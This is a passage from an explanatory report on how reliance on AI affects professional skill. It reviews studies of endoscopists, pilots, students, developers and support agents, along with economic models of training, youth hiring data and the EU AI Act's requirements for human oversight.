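The table doesn't cover a good deal of professional work. Advice on an unusual merger, for example, has no formal statement that Lean could check, no quick result and no large set of similar cases to sample. An AI debate might help the client, but the client would have to understand the law being debated. For work like this, the case for expert review is as strong as before.

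Elsewhere, expertise is mostly needed earlier, when someone writes the specification, picks the test cases or sets the threshold for a hard stop. AI is taking over parts of this work too. For example, it wrote the formal statement of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and people only had to confirm that statement.

One specification can also serve many users. The tax office could have run 50 practice returns through its AI system every morning and compared the results with the correct answers. The clerks could have done this without training, and they would have caught the error on home offices the day the rules changed, if somebody had updated the answers. The tax authority could update them once for every office in the country. Its lawyers would then be part of each office's system, and no office would need an accountant to find that mistake.

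## Does working with AI build or erode people's own skill?

The tax authority's lawyers can supply correct answers to every office only as long as they know the law. They, the physicians who review samples of prescriptions, and the programmers who choose test cases may well use AI themselves. The checks that depend on these experts will get worse if using AI weakens their skills, and may get better if it teaches them something.

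Working with AI can leave people without a skill in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A solicitor who drafted leases for ten years and has left them to AI ever since may struggle to draft one alone. Failure to form skill happens when a learner never acquires a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. A trainee who joined the same firm last year and has always left leases to AI may never learn to draft one. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing how well experienced people work without AI before and after they start using it. To detect failure to form skill, they have to compare people who learn with AI and people who learn without it.

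Records of how people use AI can't replace such tests. Anthropic has analysed more than four million conversations with its assistant, which show what people asked for and what they got. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such records don't show whether users became better at doing the work on their own. Experiments can show this, but the ones Fan reviews had about a thousand participants at most.

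### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the inside of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, often mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

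Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

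Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, which was better than without it but no better than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had got worse at working without it.

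A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

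Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, including one where the rate dropped 12 points from 39.7%. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three months, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after an average of 27 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might search less carefully without it. A doctor could probably correct that habit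 faster than relearn a lost skill.

In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, for example by scheduling regular work without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

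### Norway and Japan

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who use AI and found only the Polish study. Two other research groups have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy and not found it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done no more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least five millimetres across.

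| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards they were about as good as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Within both groups, some individuals improved and others got worse.

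This is reassuring but not conclusive. The figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of roughly five percentage points, so the study could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also judged the size of the polyps themselves, which is less dependable than laboratory confirmation of an adenoma.

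Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish doctors' performance did fall, the effect may fade once they stop using AI, as a habit would.

That explanation fits the Japanese results less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. But other things could also have improved doctors' performance over that time. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team.

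### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well pilots had kept their skills. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied the level of automation.

According to Inside Science, with the autopilot off, the pilots moved the controls themselves but still followed a computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out what to do from their instruments. With everything off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were, where they were going and where they should be. Casner called this last task "flat-out intellectual work" and said the more worrying problems appeared there.

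The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with cognitive skills, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. According to slides from NASA, hand-eye skills last if people once learned them well, while recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice. The study compared levels of automation, not the same pilots early and late in their careers, so it can't show exactly how much skill they had lost. But the pattern is a bad sign for law or accounting, where nearly all the skill is cognitive.

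Regulators have responded by asking pilots to fly by hand more often. On 4 January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The FAA cited a rise in manual handling errors and the danger that constant use of automation would make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble (AVweb, *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*). The alert recommended hand-flying when the workload is low, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2013), which also credits automation with making flights safer and more precise. The FAA repeated its call in 2017 (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017), and its European counterpart revised its own bulletin on the subject in June 2025 (EASA, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, 2025).

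Casner's results suggest that steering by hand is only part of the remedy for skill loss. A pilot who moves the controls while following a computer's instructions and reading the position off a map is mostly practising the skill that lasts best. The office equivalent would be a solicitor who types out a lease but copies every clause from an AI draft.

The clearest case of deskilling comes from accounting and involved an automated system that was not AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which accountants lost a system they had used for more than a decade and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Polish doctors, the accountants had gone years without doing the work themselves.

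### Good practice, poor exam

Learners have no earlier skill to fall back on. In the best-known experiment on them, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised as usual. A second used a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would give answers on request. A third used a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints designed by teachers.

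Tsipursky (2026) summarises the results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the ordinary group, which had no AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then sat an exam without AI. Students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the ordinary group. If the ordinary group had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the ordinary group.

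The researchers decided which students got which tool, so the tool must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't establish which habits caused the harm, because students could use the same tool in different ways. The tutor prevented the loss and greatly improved students' performance in practice, but it produced no detectable gain on the exam.

Adults can have the same trouble. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic asked 52 software developers to do a task with a programming library they didn't know. Half of them could use an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. According to Fan, it had not finished the task significantly faster than the other group.

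Such losses can still appear weeks later. Fan also describes a study by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

### When learners did better with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay about it. Only half the sessions allowed AI, and supervisors watched the students. Everyone then took a test without help.

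Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The gain in the students' own knowledge was modest, about a third of a question each on a five-question test. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and they also wrote better essays than the others when working without AI.

The study also found that students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, while those who used it like a tutor kept theirs. The evidence for this is much weaker. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject. And only 9% of the students who used AI did so mainly to have it do the work, probably fewer than ten people.

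People can also learn from AI on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With it, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how the agents performed without it. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best ones. Tsipursky cautions that this was one kind of work at one firm, and that outages are weaker evidence than a long randomised trial. Still, the agents' own performance had improved without deliberate study.

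Patent lawyers had more mixed results. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, but more of them than usual did either well or badly. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the work that others would have learned from.

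### Why do the results differ?

Many of these researchers explain the results by saying that people learn only when they keep doing the thinking themselves. This explanation is plausible and fits most of the results. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or repair the code did far worse. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for solutions. But in both experiments, as in Contractor and Reyes's, people chose how to use the AI. Fan therefore calls the explanation a strong and consistent candidate that nobody has yet established.

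Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling what the AI offers, as Bastani and colleagues did with their tutor. In an experiment that Fan cites, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy, while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them. The participants had to produce their own replies for the AI to judge. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large gain.

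Chess players have practised against computers for decades. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Players still had to find their own moves during training, and tournaments that banned computers then tested what they had learned.

Trying first seems to help too, although this evidence also depends partly on people's own choices about when to ask for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order using five logical clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal where one object belonged. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help, or who never asked, improved more. Once the researchers accounted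 for this time working alone, how often people asked made no clear difference.

Wu and colleagues set the price of AI help at random, which makes the comparison fairer. People without AI correctly placed 1.95 more objects a minute in the last part of the experiment than in the first. The gain was 1.66 for people offered help at a higher price and 1.32 for those offered it at a lower price. This order fits the theory, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

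More struggle is not always better. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), also in Fan's review, compared kinds of AI feedback in a semester-long trial with 329 students. Students given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know how to act on a prompt such as "What could be clearer here?" Feedback that combined directions with prompts worked best. The trial measured revision rather than lasting skill, but students who don't revise their work have little chance to learn from revising it.

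Time matters as well. Contractor and Reyes separate how long students study from how much they learn in each minute:

knowledge gained = minutes of study × knowledge gained per minute

Suppose AI raises the amount students learn per minute by 20%, and they respond by studying for 30% less time. They then learn 16% less in total (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), even though they learn faster. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and both groups spent equally long learning. Their result shows that AI can make an hour of study more productive, but it doesn't show whether students who have AI at home will study for as long.

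Fan cites an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. This pattern is what one would expect if students were handing in AI's answers. However, nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed.

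Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also knew that their main task was to learn, and that their pay depended on how well they did. A worker with a deadline has less reason to ask for an explanation. The support agents learned without any such instruction. Tsipursky hypothesizes that this was because they saw how each customer reacted to a suggested reply and soon had another customer to try it on, but neither study tested this. If so, the agents were in a similar position to the students in the wheel experiment, who got a result within half a minute.

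The same behaviour may help some people and harm others. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer rounds of debugging. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use went with slightly slower improvement, by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached international contests that forbid AI showed no clear slowdown. Yao thinks qualifying for those contests filters out people who let AI do their practice for them. If so, an employer can learn which kind of user an applicant is from a supervised test without AI, but not from a portfolio of finished programs.

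Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, and many used models that are now old. A stronger AI can explain more and make fewer mistakes, which should help people who want to learn. It can also finish more tasks without the learner's help. These results therefore don't show which effect will be larger with current systems.

### Are basic abilities at risk too?

People sometimes fear that AI will damage the mind more generally. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, through practice. Many skills draw on the same basic abilities, such as selective attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds.

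Cash and colleagues expect skills to suffer from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool or another person. People acquire and keep skills by practising, so if AI always does the task for them, the skill will fail to form or will decay. Basic abilities seem harder to change in either direction. People who train on memory tasks get better at those tasks but hardly improve at other kinds of thinking. If training does so little for a general ability, offloading may not harm it much.

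This is inferred from studies of training, not measured in people who have offloaded their work for years, and the effects of offloading may not be the opposite of the effects of training. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether long-term offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect.

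The distinction is little reassurance for a profession that relies on people to check AI, because a solicitor with an excellent working memory who has never learned how the local courts treat rent clauses will still miss a bad one.

### Do people get worse at finding AI's errors?

None of these studies followed people over time to see whether they became worse at finding errors in AI's work, such as whether *d*, the share of wrong answers that a checker flags in the earlier formula, falls after a year of using AI.

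Some results come close to showing how working with AI affects people's ability to check its output. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst at diagnosing errors in code, but the quiz tested what they had learned in one session, not how their checking changed. In a document that draws on Casner's study, the FAA warns that pilots quickly lose cognitive skills they don't practise, including the ability to recognise a failure. This is probably the closest parallel to checking AI, though spotting a failed instrument may take quite different abilities from spotting a plausible but wrong paragraph.

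Scores on unaided work don't show how well people judge AI work, because producing something and judging it are different tasks. Many people can see that a word is misspelled without being sure how to spell it. A solicitor who no longer drafts leases but reads a thousand AI drafts a year might get better at spotting their typical faults, as Cramton and Stephen learned the weaknesses of their chess engines. Or the solicitor might find so few errors that they start skimming.

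The Polish study leaves the same question open. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma in a patient, but not how often doctors using AI found one that it had missed. A hospital could test this with recorded colonoscopies in which the AI overlooks a known adenoma. Doctors would watch one set of recordings, with the AI's marks on the screen, before they started using the system and a different set a year later. Colleagues who had worked without AI all year would watch the same recordings. If only the doctors who used AI got worse at finding the overlooked adenomas, the hospital would know that using AI had weakened their ability to catch what it misses.

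## Can a profession keep enough experts if every employer relies on AI?

A hospital that learned its doctors were missing more of the AI's errors could retrain them. Replacing them when they retire is harder, because no hospital trains all the specialists it will need. Hospitals hire people trained elsewhere, including at each other. If every employer trains fewer people at the same time, there may eventually be too few experts to hire, even though each employer's decision was sensible for itself.

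### Who pays for training?

Employers had a reason to train too few people long before AI. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker argued that firms gain little from teaching skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker away. Many professions dealt with this by having juniors do work that covered their cost while they learned. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for contract review, which helps it recover the cost of training before the associate leaves.

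Law firms hired juniors to get routine work done, and the profession got its next experts as a by-product. Lovett calls this an "accidental alignment". Once AI can review contracts, a firm still needs senior lawyers but has less reason to hire juniors.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm £20,000 a year more than using AI for the same work, or £200,000 over ten years of training. Suppose also that one missing expert will eventually cost the profession's 500 firms a total of £500,000. Each of the 500 firms can then save £200,000 by leaving a training place empty, while bearing only about £1,000 of the resulting loss.

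### Expertise as a commons

Lovett compares this to the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of a shared pasture, which herders ruin because each gains from adding an animal while all share the damage. In Lovett's version, the pasture is the "Cognitive Commons", a profession's pool of people with deep expertise. Every employer depends on this pool, none can easily stop the others from using it, and it shrinks if nobody renews it. Even a firm with no experts of its own relies on it when it calls a consultant or trusts a regulator.

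The comparison with grazing is imperfect because the damage comes from failing to train new experts, not from hiring existing ones. Markets may correct some of this damage, since a shortage of experts raises their pay and gives more people a reason to enter the profession. But someone drawn in by high pay today may take ten years to become an expert, and the firm that trains them can still lose them to a rival.

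Lovett names five factors that affect how vulnerable an occupation is:

- how many of the tasks that beginners learn from can be left to AI
- how strictly regulation requires human expertise and supervised practice
- how visible and severe the consequences of failure are
- how well professional associations can enforce training standards
- how easily people can split the work into separate tasks

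Lovett expects software engineering, financial analysis and legal research to be more vulnerable than medicine or engineering, where regulation and safety slow the process. Lovett does not weight the factors, so it is hard to say what they predict for a field like radiology, which is heavily regulated but has many tasks that AI can do.

Lovett presents the loss of expertise across a profession as a prediction rather than an observation, and says most professions show no measurable disruption to their usual hiring. Lovett also does not think the loss is inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities had sustained shared resources for generations through rules about use, monitoring, and penalties that increased with repeated offences.

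### When is a trainee still worth having?

Economists have modeled parts of this worry mathematically. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) studies the bargain between a trainee and a firm. The trainee has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they pay by working for less than their work is worth.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI affects this bargain in two ways. AI does the simple work, so trainees have to know more before they are useful. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes it more valuable to finish the training. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with a ratio:

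expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio of expert to novice output is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path. Suppose a trained lawyer produces £300,000 of work a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces £100,000, a ratio of 3. If better AI raises these figures to £350,000 and £150,000, the ratio falls to about 2.3, and the firm has less reason to train a successor even though the lawyer produces more.

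A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose trainees work for nothing and can leave at any time to earn the full value of what they know. The firm wants to keep them for a long time, but if it teaches them too much too early, they will leave. The most it can teach at the start of a training period of T years is therefore:

trainee's starting output = trained output × e^(−rT)

Here r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value money received a year from now. Over T years of training, the trainee's free work is worth T × trained output × e^(−rT) to the firm in today's money. This value is largest when T = 1/r, and the trainee's starting output is then 1/e, or about 37%, of trained output. At a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years. If trainees must already produce half as much as a trained person to outperform AI, the firm has less left to teach, and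 training lasts only about seven years.

The model asks whether training pays the firm. A profitable course of training could still produce people who are bad at checking AI.

### Who learns from whom?

A profession could keep all its junior jobs and still lose expertise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. In the model, the best experts each take on several novices, so their methods spread and the economy grows.

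When machines take over more of the routine work, output rises immediately. But the best experts then need fewer novices, and the remaining novices go to weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Suppose each novice eventually becomes as skilled as the expert who trains them. Before automation, an expert with a skill score of 100 trains four novices. Afterward, that expert trains two, and an expert with a score of 60 trains the other two. All four still have jobs, but the average score of the next generation is 80 instead of 100.

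Automation could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but says there is little direct evidence on how new technology moves juniors between mentors.

In Ide's basic model, people learn only from the expert they work for. If AI can also spread good practice, as it seemed to among the customer support agents, a junior's choice of mentor may matter less than Ide assumes.

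### Could AI run out of human knowledge?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine what people add to public knowledge while solving their own problems. When a programmer asks about a bug on a public forum, the answer stays there for others to use. If the programmer fixes the bug privately with AI, no answer is added to the forum. They cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a large programming forum, fell as people turned to AI.

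Their model assumes that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and that human effort produces both together. AI advice about the particular case reduces the need for that effort, so each person decides better today but the community learns less. If people cut their effort sharply when AI helps, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, whereas better pooling of human knowledge always helps.

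*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse depends on how strongly people reduce their effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding an older generation would change its central results.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces some new knowledge by itself. In this version of their model, general knowledge never falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level. AI systems have already proved theorems that no person had proved, so at least in mathematics this version is closer to reality than the basic one.

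The three models describe different ways to lose expertise. Firms stop training people in Garicano and Rayo's model, people train with worse mentors in Ide's, and people stop making the effort that adds to shared knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues'. Only the first would necessarily reduce the number of junior jobs.

### A shortage that starts ten years late

A simple calculation shows how slowly a profession would notice a cut in the number of trainees. Suppose it has 100,000 experts, who each train for ten years and then work for 25. If 4,000 people start training each year and all finish, 4,000 new experts replace the 4,000 who retire. Now suppose employers cut entry by 20%, to 3,200 a year.

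For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because the people qualifying started before the cut. After that, 3,200 qualify each year while 4,000 retire:

experts after t years = 100,000 − 800 × (t − 10), for t from 10 to 35

Lovett worries that some people will qualify without learning to work independently of AI. The last column below adds this effect, assuming it applies to a quarter of those who enter after the cut.

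| Years after the cut | Qualified experts | Experts who can work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 92,000 | 84,000 |
| 35 | 80,000 | 60,000 |

Reversing the cut takes just as long to affect the number of experts. If employers notice the shortage in year 12 and restore all 4,000 places, the number of experts keeps falling until year 22, when it reaches 90,400. It stays there until year 35 and doesn't return to 100,000 until year 47. The number of trainees is a much earlier warning sign, because it starts to fall in the first year and drops from 40,000 to 32,000 in ten years.

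The profession may need fewer experts by then. Lovett's argument assumes that AI will still need human oversight, and the demand for checkers depends on three things:

experts needed = amount of work × share that experts examine × time per case

If the amount of work doubles but experts examine only 40% of it instead of all of it, the profession needs 80,000 people, the number it has after 35 years. The reduction planned in the Utah acne pilot is much larger, from examining every prescription to examining a sample of at least 10%. But the cases that still reach experts may be the difficult ones, which take longer.

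Employers risk training the wrong number of people whether they expect AI to need more human checkers or fewer. If they train too many, some will have spent ten years preparing for work that no longer exists, while a shortage will take at least ten years to correct.

### What has happened to young workers?

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses from AI in these records. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

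The 19% figure compares groups and does not estimate the number of jobs lost to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of it opened before ChatGPT was released. But the gap has kept widening, from 15% a year earlier, and comes mainly from reduced hiring. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers.

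A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC looked at new permanent contracts in France for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, the number of these contracts fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. For developers and computer engineers in this age group, it fell by 42%.

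The number of young people's permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). If fewer people leave, an employer can hire fewer replacements without having fewer juniors. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not fall significantly compared with other firms. The researchers measured firms' AI use in early 2026, well after hiring began to fall, and do not claim that AI caused the fall.

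In Canada, by contrast, a November 2026 study by the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI.

| Country and measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
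| France: new permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The evidence is mixed even within Canada. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers have had more difficulty than before finding jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. In an earlier report for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette noted that some trends began before AI was widely available, and that the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions.

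### Why hiring figures don't measure expertise

Many exposed jobs don't lead to the kind of expertise that checking requires, so we can't put the American 19% into the calculation above, where a 20% cut eventually removes a fifth of the experts. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* reports that the eight most exposed large occupations in France are all office jobs, including secretaries and accounting staff. If a firm hires fewer secretaries, the supply of judges or surgeons doesn't change. A better reason for concern is that apprentices make up 5.4% of workers in the most exposed group but 3.4% of all employees, according to the same article.

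Hiring can also fall without any loss of expertise if firms used to hire more juniors than they promoted. Hiring can stay steady while expertise declines if juniors learn less than their predecessors did or have weaker mentors. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that employment has fallen for young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and has grown for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This suggests that employers still want people with practical experience, but it doesn't show whether today's juniors are getting that experience.

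A direct measure would compare how many AI errors people who entered the profession in different years catch, but Lovett only proposes this research.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

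The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An organisation's deadline depends on that amendment.

These articles don't specify how to test an overseer's competence. They also don't require overseers to be able to do the work without AI, or employers to train the next overseer. An employer can comply by hiring someone who trained elsewhere, so the law creates demand for experts without ensuring a supply. Steady demand gives people some reason to become experts, but much professional work, such as drafting an ordinary lease, generally falls outside the high-risk category.

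### Testing the checkers

Lovett suggests that professions could require regular tests without AI as part of continuing education. There is good evidence that such tests reveal gaps in skill that assisted work hides. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did better than their classmates during practice, but not on the exam. It is less clear whether regular tests also make professionals keep up their skills. The contest programmers in Yao's study kept improving, but perhaps they would have practised for themselves anyway.

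A test of unaided work also doesn't show how well someone checks AI output. Employers could measure that by planting known errors in AI drafts, much as Dong and colleagues did with scores for teaching videos. They could then correct any planted errors the checkers missed before the drafts go out.

Employers would need to plant a lot of errors to measure changes in how well a team catches them. If a team catches 44% of 50 errors, its true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 58%. With 400 errors, the range is about 39% to 49%, which is narrow enough to detect a large decline from one year to the next. Small firms would have to pool their results. Employers would also have to count correct answers that checkers wrongly flag, or a checker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

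Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can measure how well people check for errors, but it doesn't show that they improve checking. Planted errors might make checkers more alert, but when Vicente and Matute warned people about AI errors, the results were mixed. An expert also has to write realistic AI errors to plant, so the method cannot replace experts entirely.

### Keeping a smaller group of experts

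If most people can work without deep expertise, a profession could maintain a smaller group who have it. Lovett suggests separate credentials for these experts and minimum periods of work without AI. With the same ten years of training and 25-year careers, a group of 20,000 would still need 800 new experts a year and 8,000 people in training at any time.

The navigation teams and Fogbank both suggest that this supply matters, but neither shows how small a group can become before it runs out of real work to practise on.

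Trainees in such a group may not produce enough to pay for their training. Kellogg Insight describes two ways to finance it: trainees could agree to lower pay after they qualify, or governments could offer grants and loans. It also suggests that universities could teach more general principles, so that graduates can add something to AI from the start. Garicano and Rayo's model explains why these measures could help, but doesn't test them.

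Acemoglu and colleagues' model leads to the more drastic proposal of making AI advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Patients and clients would immediately receive worse advice to guard against a collapse that so far exists only in a model. An employer can protect learning with much less harm by having trainees try a problem themselves before they see the AI's answer.

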